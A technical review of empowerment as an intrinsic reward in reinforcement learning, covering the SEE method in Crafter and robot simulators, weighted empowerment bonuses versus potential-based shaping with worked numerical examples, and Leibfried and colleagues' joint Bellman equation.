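The taxi has only 500 states, and the acrobot has only four state variables. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether empowerment produces richer behaviour in worlds with too many states to list. Its method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), trains two policies together.

The first policy is a set of skills, which are rewarded when a classifier can tell them apart. This gives the usual lower bound on the empowerment of the state where they start. The second policy, which Ji and colleagues call the potential empowerment policy, moves the agent to good starting states. Its reward at each step is the estimated empowerment of the current state, averaged over eight randomly chosen skills. It maximises the discounted sum of these rewards, so in principle it can cross a region of low empowerment to reach one where empowerment is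 higher.

Each training episode has two stages. The potential policy acts for 100 steps, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over until the episode ends. The skills therefore train in the places the potential policy reaches, and the potential policy learns from their results which of those places are worth returning to. Ji and colleagues describe the first stage as accruing empowerment and the second as spending it.

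The researchers tested SEE in three simulators. In AntSoccer, a four-legged robot shares a walled arena with a ball. BuilderBench has a robotic gripper and three cubes. Crafter is a survival game similar to Minecraft, with 17 actions, in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights enemies. For each test, the researchers chose which variables counted towards empowerment.

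| Test | Variables that count | Potential policy | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | all 42 state variables | walks to the centre of the arena and stays | walk off in different directions |
| AntSoccer | position of the ball | walks to the ball | kick and dribble it in different directions |
| BuilderBench | positions of the cubes | moves behind the cubes and stays | knock them in different directions |
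| Crafter | 12 inventory items | gathers materials and makes tools | mine, build and make further tools |

After a billion training steps in Crafter, SEE achieved 7 to 8 of the game's 22 milestones per episode without any reward for them. The milestones include collecting wood and making a pickaxe. Ji and colleagues give about 5.5 as the best earlier result for an agent with only intrinsic rewards over as many steps. However, the step counts are not fully comparable. To train its classifier in Crafter, SEE copies game states and tries out new skills from the copies, which adds 0.9 simulated steps for every step counted. A physical robot could not copy its surroundings this way.

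For the robot and gripper tests, Ji and colleagues compared SEE with two earlier methods that also seek out empowered states. VIM is Mohamed and Rezende's method of guessing the action sequence from its result. LatentGCE learns a compressed description of the world in which actions have approximately linear effects, so it can use the formula for a linear-Gaussian channel. Both measure open-loop empowerment. In Ant, both barely moved and neither reached the centre. In AntSoccer, LatentGCE sometimes reached the ball, but then kicked it into a corner, where the robot has less control over it. In BuilderBench, both disturbed the cubes but did not stay near them.

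This comparison favours SEE, but Ji and colleagues wrote much of the code for the competing methods themselves because no complete public version existed. They also shortened VIM's action sequences to 30 steps because its training was unstable. On a simple pendulum and a ball in a box, their version of LatentGCE found the correct high-empowerment region but their version of VIM did not, as in earlier published results. They did not run either method in Crafter.

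### Which parts of SEE matter

Ji and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time. When they trained the two policies in separate episodes, the skills were no longer trained in the places the potential policy reached. From the original starting point, the skills still learned to do different things, but the potential policy no longer reached the centre in Ant or the cubes in BuilderBench.

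Ji and colleagues also replaced the classifier with a more flexible one. SEE's classifier can recognise a skill only by the direction in which it moves the agent through a learned representation of the state, so skills that stay near their starting point are hard to identify. Removing this restriction in Ant produced higher estimates of empowerment but worse behaviour. In AntSoccer the skills barely moved the ball, which visited 280 of the arena's 576 squares during training, against 539 with the original classifier. A flexible classifier can learn to recognise tiny movements and reward the agent for making them. For the same reason, they add noise to the classifier's input states in Ant, AntSoccer and BuilderBench.

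The results in Crafter also show that useful behaviour does not always go with high empowerment. The skills' reward has a normalising term that makes it a valid lower bound but discourages exploration. SEE omits the term for the first 30% of training and then phases it in. A variant that never included the term achieved the highest count, more than nine milestones, although its values were no longer estimates of empowerment. A variant that included it from the start achieved far fewer. The milestone count is therefore good evidence that SEE explores the game well, but weak evidence that maximising empowerment is the reason.

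### Tools, survival and shelter

Earlier work had predicted that empowered agents would collect resources, modify their surroundings and try to stay alive, but had shown this only in small worlds. Ji and colleagues report all three in Crafter. The agent gathers wood and saplings, builds a crafting table and uses it to make other tools. It also avoids or kills zombies and skeletons. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learns to survive, but it does not learn the more complex crafting.

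Early in training, when enemies appear at night, the agent builds a "house" by surrounding itself with plants and crafting tables. Ji and colleagues interpret this as a defence that preserves the agent's future control. They show selected examples from all five training runs, but do not report how often the agent builds a house or whether houses help it survive.

Some of the building may instead be a by-product of using up items in different ways. Only the inventory counts towards empowerment in this test, and placing a plant or a table uses up items, so it gives a skill an effect the classifier can recognise. An experiment that let the agent place objects without using up items, or removed the enemies, could separate the two explanations.

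### What the designer still chooses

All these agents worked without a task reward, but their designers' choices of sensors, horizon and actions still shaped what they sought.

In SEE, for example, Ji and colleagues restrict empowerment in Crafter to the inventory because they do not want the agent to value precise control over its health, hunger and thirst. Otherwise, a skill that deliberately lowered the agent's health would count as an additional option. The restriction is sensible, but it is also a judgement about which parts of the game are worth controlling, which a reward would normally express. The agent can still see its health when it decides how to act, and dying still ends its control of the inventory.

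The Ant and AntSoccer tests use the same robot and arena. In Ant, all 42 variables count towards empowerment and the robot goes to the centre. In AntSoccer, only the ball counts and the robot goes to the ball. The tests also differ because the ball in AntSoccer starts at the centre, and the robot has already covered 80% of the distance to it. The skills show the effect of this choice of variables more clearly, since they spread the robot around the arena in Ant and the ball in AntSoccer.

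Sensors also affect how groups behave. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) simulated a flock of 125 agents, each of which greedily maximised its empowerment over its own heading. Under an ordinary flocking rule, the agents soon all face the same way, but the empowered agents resisted this loss of individual control and split into two streams travelling in opposite directions. In an earlier model by Charlesworth and Turner, agents kept open as many different future views of their neighbours as possible, and they stayed together and faced the same way. The comparison is only suggestive because the two models differ in more than their sensors, but Shah and colleagues do list the sensor, the horizon and the power limit among the settings that tune a group's behaviour.

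Salge and Polani call the horizon the central free parameter of the calculation. A short horizon can miss control entirely. In Belikov's example, a world shows nothing until the second step, when it displays 1 if the agent's two actions differed and 0 if they were the same. If the agent cannot remember its first action, each action on its own appears to have no effect. Empowerment measured over both steps is 1 bit. A short horizon can also miss benefits that arrive late. A robot that protects a person's empowerment over the next few seconds might stop a bullet, but it would resist a restriction that limits the person now and leaves them with more choices in ten years.

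The acrobot's "balance" action shows that the choice of actions can also carry information about the goal. How an agent models others is a further choice that can affect how it ranks states. Salge and Polani describe a dungeon game in which a computer-controlled companion treated the human player as equally likely to take any action, including shooting it. The companion therefore kept out of the player's line of fire. When they had it assume instead that the player would not kill it, the companion was less inclined to flee. The new assumption changed its ranking of positions, although the game and the principle stayed the same.

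Empowerment seems to need less guidance than a reward. Jung and colleagues used the same formula for a pendulum, a bicycle and an acrobot without specifying a target state for any of them. But to tune the horizon and the noise, they still needed to know what the right behaviour looked like.

### Controllable but useless objects

An agent that values control for its own sake may settle on something easy to control but useless. Belikov describes an agent that becomes fixated on a switch with many settings, and compares it to a person hooked on a computer game. If the agent could turn the switch to any of 100 settings in one step, its empowerment beside the switch would be at least log 100, or about 4.61 nats. That is more than the 4.11 nats an agent gets from five steps of free movement on an infinite grid. The agent has no reason to leave, because the switch stays just as controllable however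 often the agent turns it.

A designer could hide the switch from the sensors, much as SEE hides the player's health, but would first have to know which objects are useless. Belikov doubts that any change to the agent will solve the problem, since rewards based on curiosity have similar traps. He proposes changing the environment so that each action uses some energy. If the agent's energy fell below a critical level, its movements would become noisy or some actions would stop working, which would lower its empowerment. It could recharge only at certain places. Belikov expects such an agent to alternate between playing with the switch and returning to recharge, as an animal alternates between play and foraging.

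This is only a proposal. Crafter has something similar, since the player has to eat and drink, but Ji and colleagues did not test a version without these needs. The remedy also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. A greedy agent with a five-step horizon would respond to its falling energy only a few steps before the critical level, when the nearest charger might be twenty steps away. An agent that maximises the discounted sum of empowerment could learn to leave in time. After recharging, it would probably return to the same switch, because that would still be the most controllable thing it had found.

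Other agents could also interrupt this kind of fixation by disturbing the switch or competing for it. Belikov points out that this fails if the others are predictable, or if each agent has its own switch. Another agent can even serve as the switch if it repeats every message it receives. The sender then has perfect control over what it hears next, and the sender's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of possible messages. Two such agents could exchange meaningless messages indefinitely.

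## Adding empowerment to the task reward as a weighted bonus

The simplest way to give an agent both a task and a preference for keeping its options open is to add the two signals together. At each step the agent receives

αR(s, a) + βE(s),

where R is the task reward, E(s) is the empowerment of the current state, and α and β are weights that the designer chooses. The designer calculates E(s) beforehand and does not change it while the agent learns the task. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe a weighted sum as a common way to combine a task reward with an intrinsic one, and they list empowerment among the intrinsic rewards in wide use.

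### An ordinary decision problem with a different solution

The agent now maximises the expected value of Σₜ γᵗ [αR(sₜ, aₜ) + βE(sₜ)]. Leibfried, Pascual-Díaz and Grau-Moya (2019), in *A Unified Bellman Optimality Principle Combining Reward Maximization and Empowerment*, point out that this is still an ordinary MDP, because the bonus depends only on the state and does not change over time. The states, actions and transition probabilities are the same as before, and the expression in brackets is just another reward function. The best achievable value satisfies the usual Bellman equation,

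V(s) = max over a of [αR(s, a) + βE(s) + γ Σₛ' p(s' | s, a) V(s')],

so the designer can use any standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This convenience depends on E being fixed. If the empowerment term depended on the policy the agent was still learning, the reward would change whenever the policy did, and the agent would have to learn both terms jointly.

The solution may still differ from that of the original task. The agent collects βE(s) whatever it does in s, so this term does not affect its choice there. But V(s') includes the bonuses of all later states, which depend on the action. The agent may therefore accept a smaller task reward to spend more time in empowered states. Sometimes the designer wants this, for instance if a robot could finish slightly sooner by destroying a bridge it may need for its next job, but it can also stop the agent from doing the task at all.

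### An agent that never finishes

Suppose an agent is in a hub with four actions. One keeps it in the hub, two lead to side rooms with less empowerment, and the fourth leads to the goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. The four actions lead to four distinct states, so the hub has E = log 4 = 1.386 nats. The agent's actions have no effect after the task ends, so the goal has E = 0. Let α = 1 and γ = 0.9.

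Staying in the hub forever earns 1.386β × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 13.86β. Entering the goal at once earns 10 + 1.386β, because the agent collects one bonus for the step it spends in the hub. The two totals are equal when 12.48β = 10, so the agent never finishes the task if β exceeds about 0.80.

No value of β makes the agent wait a little and then enter the goal. Waiting k steps before entering earns 13.86β + 0.9ᵏ(10 − 12.48β). If the term in brackets is positive, the agent does best to enter immediately, and if it is negative, each further step of waiting raises the total. With a time limit, an agent with a large β would enter the goal on the last permitted step to collect both the bonuses and the reward. A designer who checked only whether the agent reached the goal would not notice the delay.

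The threshold also depends on how much the agent values the future. For a goal reward G, the agent never finishes if

β/α > G(1 − γ) / (γE).

Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers the limit in the hub from 0.80 to 0.073. A higher γ gives more weight to the endless series of later bonuses, so a much smaller β is enough to keep the agent from the goal.

One possible remedy is to subtract log 4 from the empowerment of every state in which the task continues, so that the bonus is never positive. Staying in the hub then earns no bonus, and the agent enters the goal for any β. But an agent in a dead end with E = 0 would lose 1.386β at every step. If it could end the task by failing, for a penalty of 10, it would do so whenever β exceeded 0.80.

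In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) observed an agent avoiding its goal in this way, although their bonus was not empowerment. In the Mountain Car problem, a weak car in a valley has to back up one slope to gain enough momentum to reach a flag on the other. Each step gives a reward of −1, and an episode ends at the flag or after 200 steps. Lidayan and colleagues added a bonus for the car's distance from the lowest point of the valley. The car climbed further early in training, but it eventually learned to avoid the flag and keep collecting the bonus. An empowerment bonus may create a similar incentive wherever success ends the episode. In one of Leibfried and colleagues' grid worlds, pure empowerment gives the goal a low value because reaching it ends the episode.

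### Why β has no natural value

Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number never changes which policies are optimal, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes, so only the ratio β/α matters. Yu and colleagues use a single weight λ, adding λ times the intrinsic reward to 1 − λ times the task reward. Equal weights do not give the two rewards equal importance, because the rewards have different units. Setting λ to 0.5 makes β/α equal to 1, and the agent in the hub would then never finish.

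Empowerment over n steps cannot exceed n log |A|, the logarithm of the number of action sequences. Task rewards have no such limit, since a designer could make the goal worth 10 or 10,000 and describe the same task.

The size of the empowerment term also depends on the designer's choices:

- **Units.** In bits, the hub's empowerment is 2 instead of 1.386, and the threshold for β falls to 0.56. An agent with β = 0.7 would finish the task if the designer measured empowerment in nats, but not in bits.
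- **Horizon.** On the infinite grid, lengthening the horizon from one step to five makes the bonus about two and a half times as large for the same β.
- **Noise.** In a linear-Gaussian channel, if the noise is already small, reducing its standard deviation tenfold adds about 2.3 nats for each dimension the agent controls.

The limit on empowerment does make it possible to bound the harm. All the bonuses together are worth between 0 and βn log |A| / (1 − γ). The agent will therefore never give up more than

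βn log |A| / (α(1 − γ))

of task return to gain empowerment. In the hub, with n = 1, this guarantees that the agent enters the goal if β is below 0.72, which is close to the true threshold of 0.80. With β = 0.1 the agent can lose at most 1.39 of the task return if γ = 0.9. If γ = 0.99, the bound is 13.9, more than the goal is worth, so it guarantees nothing. A designer can use the bound to choose β, but only after deciding how much task return to risk.

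Leibfried and colleagues add an empowerment bonus to the reward of an existing algorithm, soft actor-critic, and call their method Actor-Critic with Intrinsic Empowerment (ACIE). The bonus is the one-step mutual information under a policy trained to maximise the discounted sum of that quantity, so it is effective empowerment in this report's terms. A second learner estimated the bonus during training, so it was not strictly fixed beforehand. They chose the weights α = 10 and β = 0.1 after trials on two simulated robots, and capped the bonus at an absolute value of 20.

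With these weights, ACIE learned faster at first than the existing methods on three pendulum tasks. It also improved soft actor-critic on two harder robots, the one-legged Hopper and the human-shaped Humanoid, but it did not help on every task. Leibfried and colleagues suggest that reward and empowerment sometimes conflict, because a task may give high rewards in states with little empowerment. Another possible explanation is that all the robots used the same pair of weights. Leibfried and colleagues propose varying the balance between reward and empowerment during training.

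### Rewarding changes in empowerment instead

Adding the bonus differently removes the incentive to delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a soccer-playing agent that receives a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. The lesson, according to teaching slides from Brown University (2024), is that without discounting, a safe bonus should add up to zero around any closed loop. The weighted bonus does not meet this condition, because an agent that stays in the hub completes a one-step loop and earns 1.386β each time.

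Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a general form of bonus that avoids the problem. The designer chooses any function Φ of states, called a potential, and adds

F(s, a, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

to the task reward. With Φ = βE, the agent gains when it moves to a much more empowered state and loses when it leaves one. This is potential-based shaping.

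To see why it leaves the optimal policy unchanged, add up the discounted bonuses along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) terms cancel, as do the γ²Φ(s₂) terms, and after T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains. The term γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows if γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, which it is because empowerment over a finite list of actions is bounded. The policy does not affect the starting state s₀, so Φ(s₀) is the same for every policy. Every policy's return therefore falls by the same amount, βE(s₀), and their ranking does not change.

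If the task can end early, the last potential has to be zero for the same result to hold. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gives this as the one requirement on the potential when episodes are finite. The hub example meets it because E = 0 at the goal:

| | Task reward alone | Weighted bonus βE | Shaping with Φ = βE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal at once | 10 | 10 + 1.386β | 10 − 1.386β |
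| Stay in the hub forever | 0 | 13.86β | −1.386β |
| Advantage of entering | 10 | 10 − 12.48β | 10 |

Under shaping, the agent earns 0.9 × 1.386β − 1.386β = −0.1386β for each step in the hub, which adds up to −1.386β. The advantage of entering is therefore 10 regardless of β. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) states that, in general, shaping lowers the optimal value of every state by Φ(s). The hub's optimal value falls from 10 to 10 − 1.386β.

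A time limit can break the guarantee. If the simulation stops after ten steps while the agent is still in the hub, the final potential is 1.386β instead of zero. The remaining term is 0.9¹⁰ × 1.386β, or about 0.48β, and the agent would stay in the hub if β exceeded about 20.7. The designer can prevent this by setting the potential to zero at the cutoff.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any additive bonus without this form may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, traces the positive result to work by Porteus in 1975 and points out that the converse relies on an assumption about the transition dynamics. A weighted bonus can still be harmless. In the hub, an agent with β = 0.5 finishes, but the designer needs to know the goal's value and the discount to be sure of that.

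### What shaping gives up

Potential-based shaping cannot make an agent keep its options open. If the task reward is zero everywhere, every policy earns the same return, −βE(s₀), so the agent has no reason to prefer one to another. The pendulum agent that swung itself upright by following empowerment would have no incentive to do so under shaping. Similarly, if two routes to a goal are equally good for the task but one destroys a bridge, shaping gives the agent no reason to choose the route that leaves the bridge intact.

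The choice between a weighted bonus and shaping therefore depends on why the designer is adding empowerment. A designer who wants the agent to preserve options, even if it does the task less well, needs a method that can change the optimal policy, such as the weighted bonus or a rule that ranks empowerment second to the task. If empowerment is only a hint about where to look for reward, shaping is safer.

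These conclusions assume that the agent takes the whole future into account. An agent that looks only one step ahead maximises R + γβE(s') − βE(s), and with no task reward this is the same as greedy empowerment maximisation. In the hub, such an agent would refuse to enter the goal if β exceeded about 8.0. Lidayan and colleagues prove a limit on the loss for an agent that plans k steps ahead, which is

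2γᵏ(Φ_max + R_max γ/(1 − γ)),

where Φ_max and R_max are the largest sizes of the potential and the reward. The limit shrinks towards zero as k grows.

For an agent that does learn the long-term values, shaping affects only the learning process. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that an agent with shaping makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent with no bonus whose value estimates start at Φ. Shaping with βE is therefore like starting the agent's estimate of the hub's value at 1.386β. Experience gradually corrects this estimate, but until then it influences which actions the agent tries.

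A useful potential resembles the optimal value function. If Φ(s) equalled the optimal value V(s), the shaped value would be zero in every state, and the agent could choose correctly by looking only at its next shaped reward. Empowerment should therefore help when it rises on the way to the goal, as it roughly does for a pendulum that has to stand upright. If the goal is at a dead end in a maze, empowerment falls on the way there, and shaping would initially guide the agent in the wrong direction.

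Moving to a state with higher empowerment can still earn a negative bonus. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, moving from a state with 1.0 nats to one with 1.1 earns 0.9 × 1.1 − 1.0 = −0.01. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that adding a suitable constant to the potential can improve exploration without changing the preferences it encodes. For example, subtracting 1.386 from the potential of every non-terminal state raises the bonus for this move to about +0.13. The optimal policy stays the same as long as terminal states keep a potential of zero.

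Lidayan and colleagues found that a bonus based on a potential does not always speed up learning. When they used the Mountain Car's distance from the bottom of the valley as the potential, the agent no longer had an incentive to avoid the flag, but it learned no faster than without a bonus. They suggest this is because a car that climbs higher soon loses more of the bonus when it rolls back, which it has to do to gain momentum.

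Shaping did help in their second experiment, in which a program learned a strategy for choosing between two levers. One lever gave a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the strategy had ten pulls to find and use the better one. Lidayan and colleagues counted how often the strategy pulled the first lever that gave a reward. When they used this count directly as a bonus, the program settled on a strategy that stuck too rigidly with that lever, even if it was the worse one. When they used the count as a potential, the program learned faster than without a bonus and still found the best strategy.

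### Predicting when a bonus will mislead

Lidayan and colleagues also offer a theory of why some bonuses help and others harm. They treat everything the agent has observed as part of its state, which turns learning into a decision problem called a Bayes-adaptive MDP, or BAMDP. The value of a situation then has two parts. The value of information is what the agent gains from what it has learned about its world, and the value of opportunity is what its physical position would be worth given only its initial beliefs. A bonus helps if it corrects the agent's misjudgement of either part, and misleads the agent if it poorly matches the true value.

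In this theory, empowerment gives information about both parts. Mutual information is H(A | s) − H(A | S', s). Lidayan and colleagues interpret the first term as encouraging the agent to try different actions, which may yield useful information. The second term lowers the score of states where the agent's actions no longer have predictable effects, such as being caught by a predator, so it acts as a warning of danger. By this reasoning, an empowerment bonus should work well where losing control also means losing reward, and badly where success requires giving up control, as in the hub.

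Another of their experiments shows that the first term by itself can draw an agent away from the task reward. The agent could pull any of 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, and it received a bonus for the variety of its last ten pulls. It found the correct lever but kept alternating between it and the others to earn the bonus. Empowerment would not cause this particular problem, because the world had only one state. The levers could not be told apart by their results, so the second term would cancel the first.

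The theory extends potential-based shaping to potentials that depend on the agent's whole history. If an agent is learning an ordinary policy and the potential is bounded and never decreases, the learned policy eventually ends up close to optimal. The empowerment of the current state rises and falls, so it doesn't meet this condition, but the highest empowerment found so far would. A fixed empowerment function E(s) doesn't need the extension, because the 1999 result covers any function of the current state.

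Using an estimate of E that improves during training is less straightforward, because the potential changes over time. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a 2012 proof by Devlin and Kudenko that such changes do not affect the optimal policy. Lidayan and colleagues object that this proof does not cover tasks divided into episodes, so it is not enough on its own for them.

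Lidayan and colleagues think almost any bonus can easily be converted by using the quantity behind it as a potential. They do not try this with empowerment, and apparently no one has published a test of it. Designers also often choose direct bonuses for other quantities. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, a study of a running humanoid robot, notes that most successful reinforcement learning in robotics has used direct bonuses without the guarantee. Earlier studies that found faster learning with potential-based shaping mostly used grid worlds or other simple systems.

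## Learning reward and empowerment in one Bellman equation

A fixed bonus rewards the agent for being in an empowered state, whatever it does there. Leibfried and colleagues also proposed a way to reward the agent for how it acts, so that it receives both the task reward and an information reward by following one policy.

### The joint objective

The agent looks for the policy π that maximises the expected value of

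Σₜ γᵗ [αR(sₜ, aₜ) + β log( p(aₜ | sₜ₊₁, sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ) )].

The first term is the weighted task reward. The second compares two probabilities of the action the agent took. Imagine an observer who knows the policy and the dynamics. Before seeing the result, the observer gives the action the probability π(a | s). After seeing the next state, the observer updates this to p(a | s', s) by Bayes' rule:

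p(a | s', s) = p(s' | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ_b p(s' | s, b) π(b | s).

This is the inverse dynamics model of the policy. The logarithm is positive when the result makes the action easier to guess and negative when it makes the action harder to guess. Suppose the agent uses two actions equally often, and each produces its own result 90% of the time and the other action's result 10% of the time. A step with the intended result gives log(0.9/0.5), or 0.59 nats, and a step with the other result gives log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61 nats, for an average of 0.37 nats. In general, the average is the mutual information between action and next state under the agent's own policy, so it is one-step effective empowerment and is never negative.

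At one extreme, every action leads to a different state. The observer can then always identify the action, so p = 1 and the term becomes −log π(a | s). Its average is the entropy of the policy, so the agent gets the most reward from the term by taking all its actions equally often. At the other extreme, all actions have the same outcome. The observer cannot learn anything about the action from the next state, so p = π and the term is log 1 = 0, however the agent varies its actions.

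In *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning*, Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021) worked out what happens in between for deterministic worlds. The term equals −log of the total probability of all actions that lead to the same state as the action taken. Suppose there are three equally likely actions, and two of them lead to the same state. The term is 0.41 nats for each of those two and 1.10 for the third, for an average of 0.64. Taking the third action half the time raises the average to log 2, or 0.69. An entropy bonus would keep the three actions equally likely, so the agent would reach the shared state twice as often as the other one.

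The difference also matters when two actions lead to the same state but one earns less reward. An agent with an entropy bonus continues to use both. Under the joint objective, the agent stops using the less rewarding action, because using both adds no information.

### A reward that depends on the policy

The empowerment reward for a step depends on how often the agent takes it, unlike the reward in an ordinary MDP. If an agent goes left 99% of the time and right 1% of the time, and the two actions have different outcomes, a step to the right earns 4.6 nats. That reward shrinks as the agent goes right more often, falling to 0.69 nats once it goes right half the time. The inverse dynamics model depends on the policy, and the best policy depends on the inverse dynamics model, so the usual Bellman equation does not apply directly.

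Leibfried and colleagues get round this by treating the inverse model as a second thing to optimise. They replace p with an arbitrary guess q and write

V(s) = max over π and q of E[αR(s, a) + β log( q(a | s', s) / π(a | s) ) + γV(s')].

The average information term is highest when q is the true inverse model, as in the variational lower bound of Mohamed and Rezende. Maximising over both the policy and q therefore gives the same answer as the original problem.

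### Two nested loops

The inner loop finds the best π and q in each state while holding the values V of later states fixed. It alternates between two updates:

1. Given π, set q to the true inverse model, using Bayes' rule.
2. Given q, make π(a | s) proportional to exp( (α/β)R(s, a) + E[log q(a | s', s) + (γ/β)V(s')] ).

This is a modified Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. In each round, the standard algorithm multiplies an action's probability by exp(d(a)), where d(a) measures how distinctive the action's outcomes are. The modified version adds the action's expected task value, (αR + γE[V(s')])/β, to d(a). An action therefore becomes more likely if its outcomes are distinctive, its reward is high, or it leads to valuable states. If all actions start equally likely, the result after M rounds is provably within β log |A| / M of the best possible.

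The outer loop uses the result to update the values,

V(s) ← β log Σₐ exp( (α/β)R(s, a) + E[log q(a | s', s) + (γ/β)V(s')] ),

and then runs the inner loop again. The expression β log Σ exp(x/β) acts as a soft maximum. When β is close to zero, it picks out the largest x, and when β is larger, the other actions also contribute. Rosas, Hyland and Polani (2026), in *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making*, show that the closely related log-average-exp is one of the ways of combining uncertain returns that still allow a step-by-step Bellman equation.

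Leibfried and colleagues prove that the outer loop converges to a single set of values. For any fixed pair of π and q, the information term is another fixed reward, so the pair has a unique value function. They also show that the best values over all pairs satisfy the joint equation and that no other values do. The policy need not be unique, because if two actions have the same reward and the same outcome, any division of probability between them is equally good.

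Each pass of the outer loop multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ. Starting from V = 0, the error after i passes is at most

γⁱ η / (1 − γ), where η = α max |R| + β log |A|.

With nine actions, rewards of at most 2, γ = 0.95 and both weights equal to 1, this guarantees an error below 0.01 after 177 passes. Only 14 passes are needed when γ = 0.6. The guarantee assumes that the inner loop converges on every pass and that the states and actions are few enough to list. The total computation grows with the number of passes, inner rounds and actions, and with the square of the number of states.

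At the solution, the optimal policy is

π*(a | s) = exp( (αR(s, a) + E[β log q*(a | s', s) + γV*(s')] − V*(s)) / β ).

### What the agent does at a goal

A small example shows how this differs from a fixed bonus. Suppose an agent can either wait where it is or enter a goal, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the task. Let α = 1 and γ = 0.9. The two actions have different outcomes, so the state has an empowerment of log 2. A fixed bonus of β log 2 leads the agent to enter at once if β is below about 1.60, and never to enter if β is higher. Under the joint objective, the agent enters with a fixed probability at each step:

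| β | Chance of entering at each step, fixed bonus | Chance of entering at each step, joint objective |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.44 |
| very large | 0 | 0.16 |

The joint objective has no threshold at which the agent abandons the task. Even an agent that maximizes only information enters the goal about one time in six, because an agent that always waits is perfectly predictable and earns nothing. However, the agent also sometimes waits at small values of β, where a fixed bonus would do no harm. An entropy bonus would produce exactly the same probabilities here, because the two actions never lead to the same outcome.

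The information term averages between 0 and log |A| per step, so the earlier bound on lost task return still holds with a horizon of one.

### Older equations as special cases

Leibfried and colleagues recover several known methods by fixing parts of the equation. With α = 1 and β approaching zero, the soft maximum becomes an ordinary maximum and the outer loop becomes standard value iteration. With α = 0 and β = 1, the agent maximises a discounted sum of one-step effective empowerment. If γ then approaches zero, only the current step counts and V(s) is the one-step empowerment E(s).

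If q does not depend on the next state and gives every action the probability 1/|A|, the information term becomes −log π(a | s) − log |A|, which is an entropy bonus minus a constant. Soft Q-learning and soft actor-critic (SAC), two widely used algorithms that reward the agent for varying its actions, use this objective. If q is some other fixed policy that does not depend on the next state, the term penalizes the agent for departing from that policy. Making q depend on the next state turns this penalty into a reward, since the agent can then depart from any fixed policy as long as its action can be inferred from the next state.

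### Using options and keeping them

The joint objective rewards an agent for using its options rather than for having them. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) calls this "realized" empowerment. An agent at a crossroads with four open roads earns log 4 only if it takes each road a quarter of the time.

In the second method that Leibfried and colleagues propose, the agent first solves the equation with α = 0 and β = 1 to find a fixed bonus for each state, and a separate policy then does the task. That policy can go north every time and still collect the bonus for standing at the crossroads. This method seems the more natural choice for a designer who wants an agent to keep its options open while doing a job efficiently.

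The two aims overlap because the agent maximises a sum over time. Belikov notes that a policy can learn both to approach the capacity of its current state and to visit states with high capacity. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (Lucas and Precup, 2026) shows how these aims conflict in a world with two states. In state 1, one of the agent's two actions reliably keeps it there and the other reliably moves it to state 0, where its actions give it no control. Lucas and Precup searched all policies in steps of 0.01 and found that the one with the most information overall chooses to stay in state 1 about two thirds of the time. Choosing both actions equally often would give slightly more information per visit (0.69 nats against 0.64), but the agent would leave state 1 more often.

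A sum of one-step terms also differs from empowerment over a long horizon. Leibfried and colleagues use single steps because the agent then needs no separate policy for whole sequences of actions, and they argue that the sum still favours states from which many others are reachable. It does so only roughly, because it counts distinguishable paths, whereas n-step empowerment counts distinguishable destinations. For example, an agent that must step left or right along an endless corridor earns log 2 per step, as does an agent in a binary tree where every choice leads somewhere new. Their totals after ten steps are the same, although the first agent could be in any of 11 places and the second in any of 1,024.

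### The grid worlds

Leibfried and colleagues first tested the equation on a grid of 16 × 16 cells, with a reward of 2 for reaching a goal in the lower left. The agent can stay still or move to any of the eight neighbouring cells, and its moves always succeed. With α = 0 and β = 1, values are highest in the upper right, where the most space is open, and lowest near corners and dead ends. From an open cell the agent has nine possible outcomes, or 2.20 nats, while from a corner it has only four, or 1.39. As α rises and β falls, the highest values move towards the goal. At α = 1 and β = 0, the values are those of an ordinary task and fall with distance from the goal.

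The second grid is noisier, with only 20% of moves going where the agent intends. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching a goal in the upper right gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount is 0.6, so the agent mostly considers the next few steps. When only information counts, the highest values are in the middle of each room and at the door between them.

These maps support the claim that summed one-step terms can recover the usual picture of empowerment, in which open places score high and dead ends score low. They are less informative about the trade-off, because they show the value of each cell but not the agent's behavior, so a reader can't tell at what ratio of β to α the agent would start to take detours or neglect the goal.

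### From tables to neural networks

Robots have continuous states and actions, so the two loops cannot list them all in tables. Leibfried and colleagues replaced the tables with neural networks and called the result Empowered Actor-Critic (EAC). An actor-critic method trains one network to choose actions (the actor) and others to estimate how good they are (the critics). EAC adds an inverse dynamics model and a model that predicts the next state.

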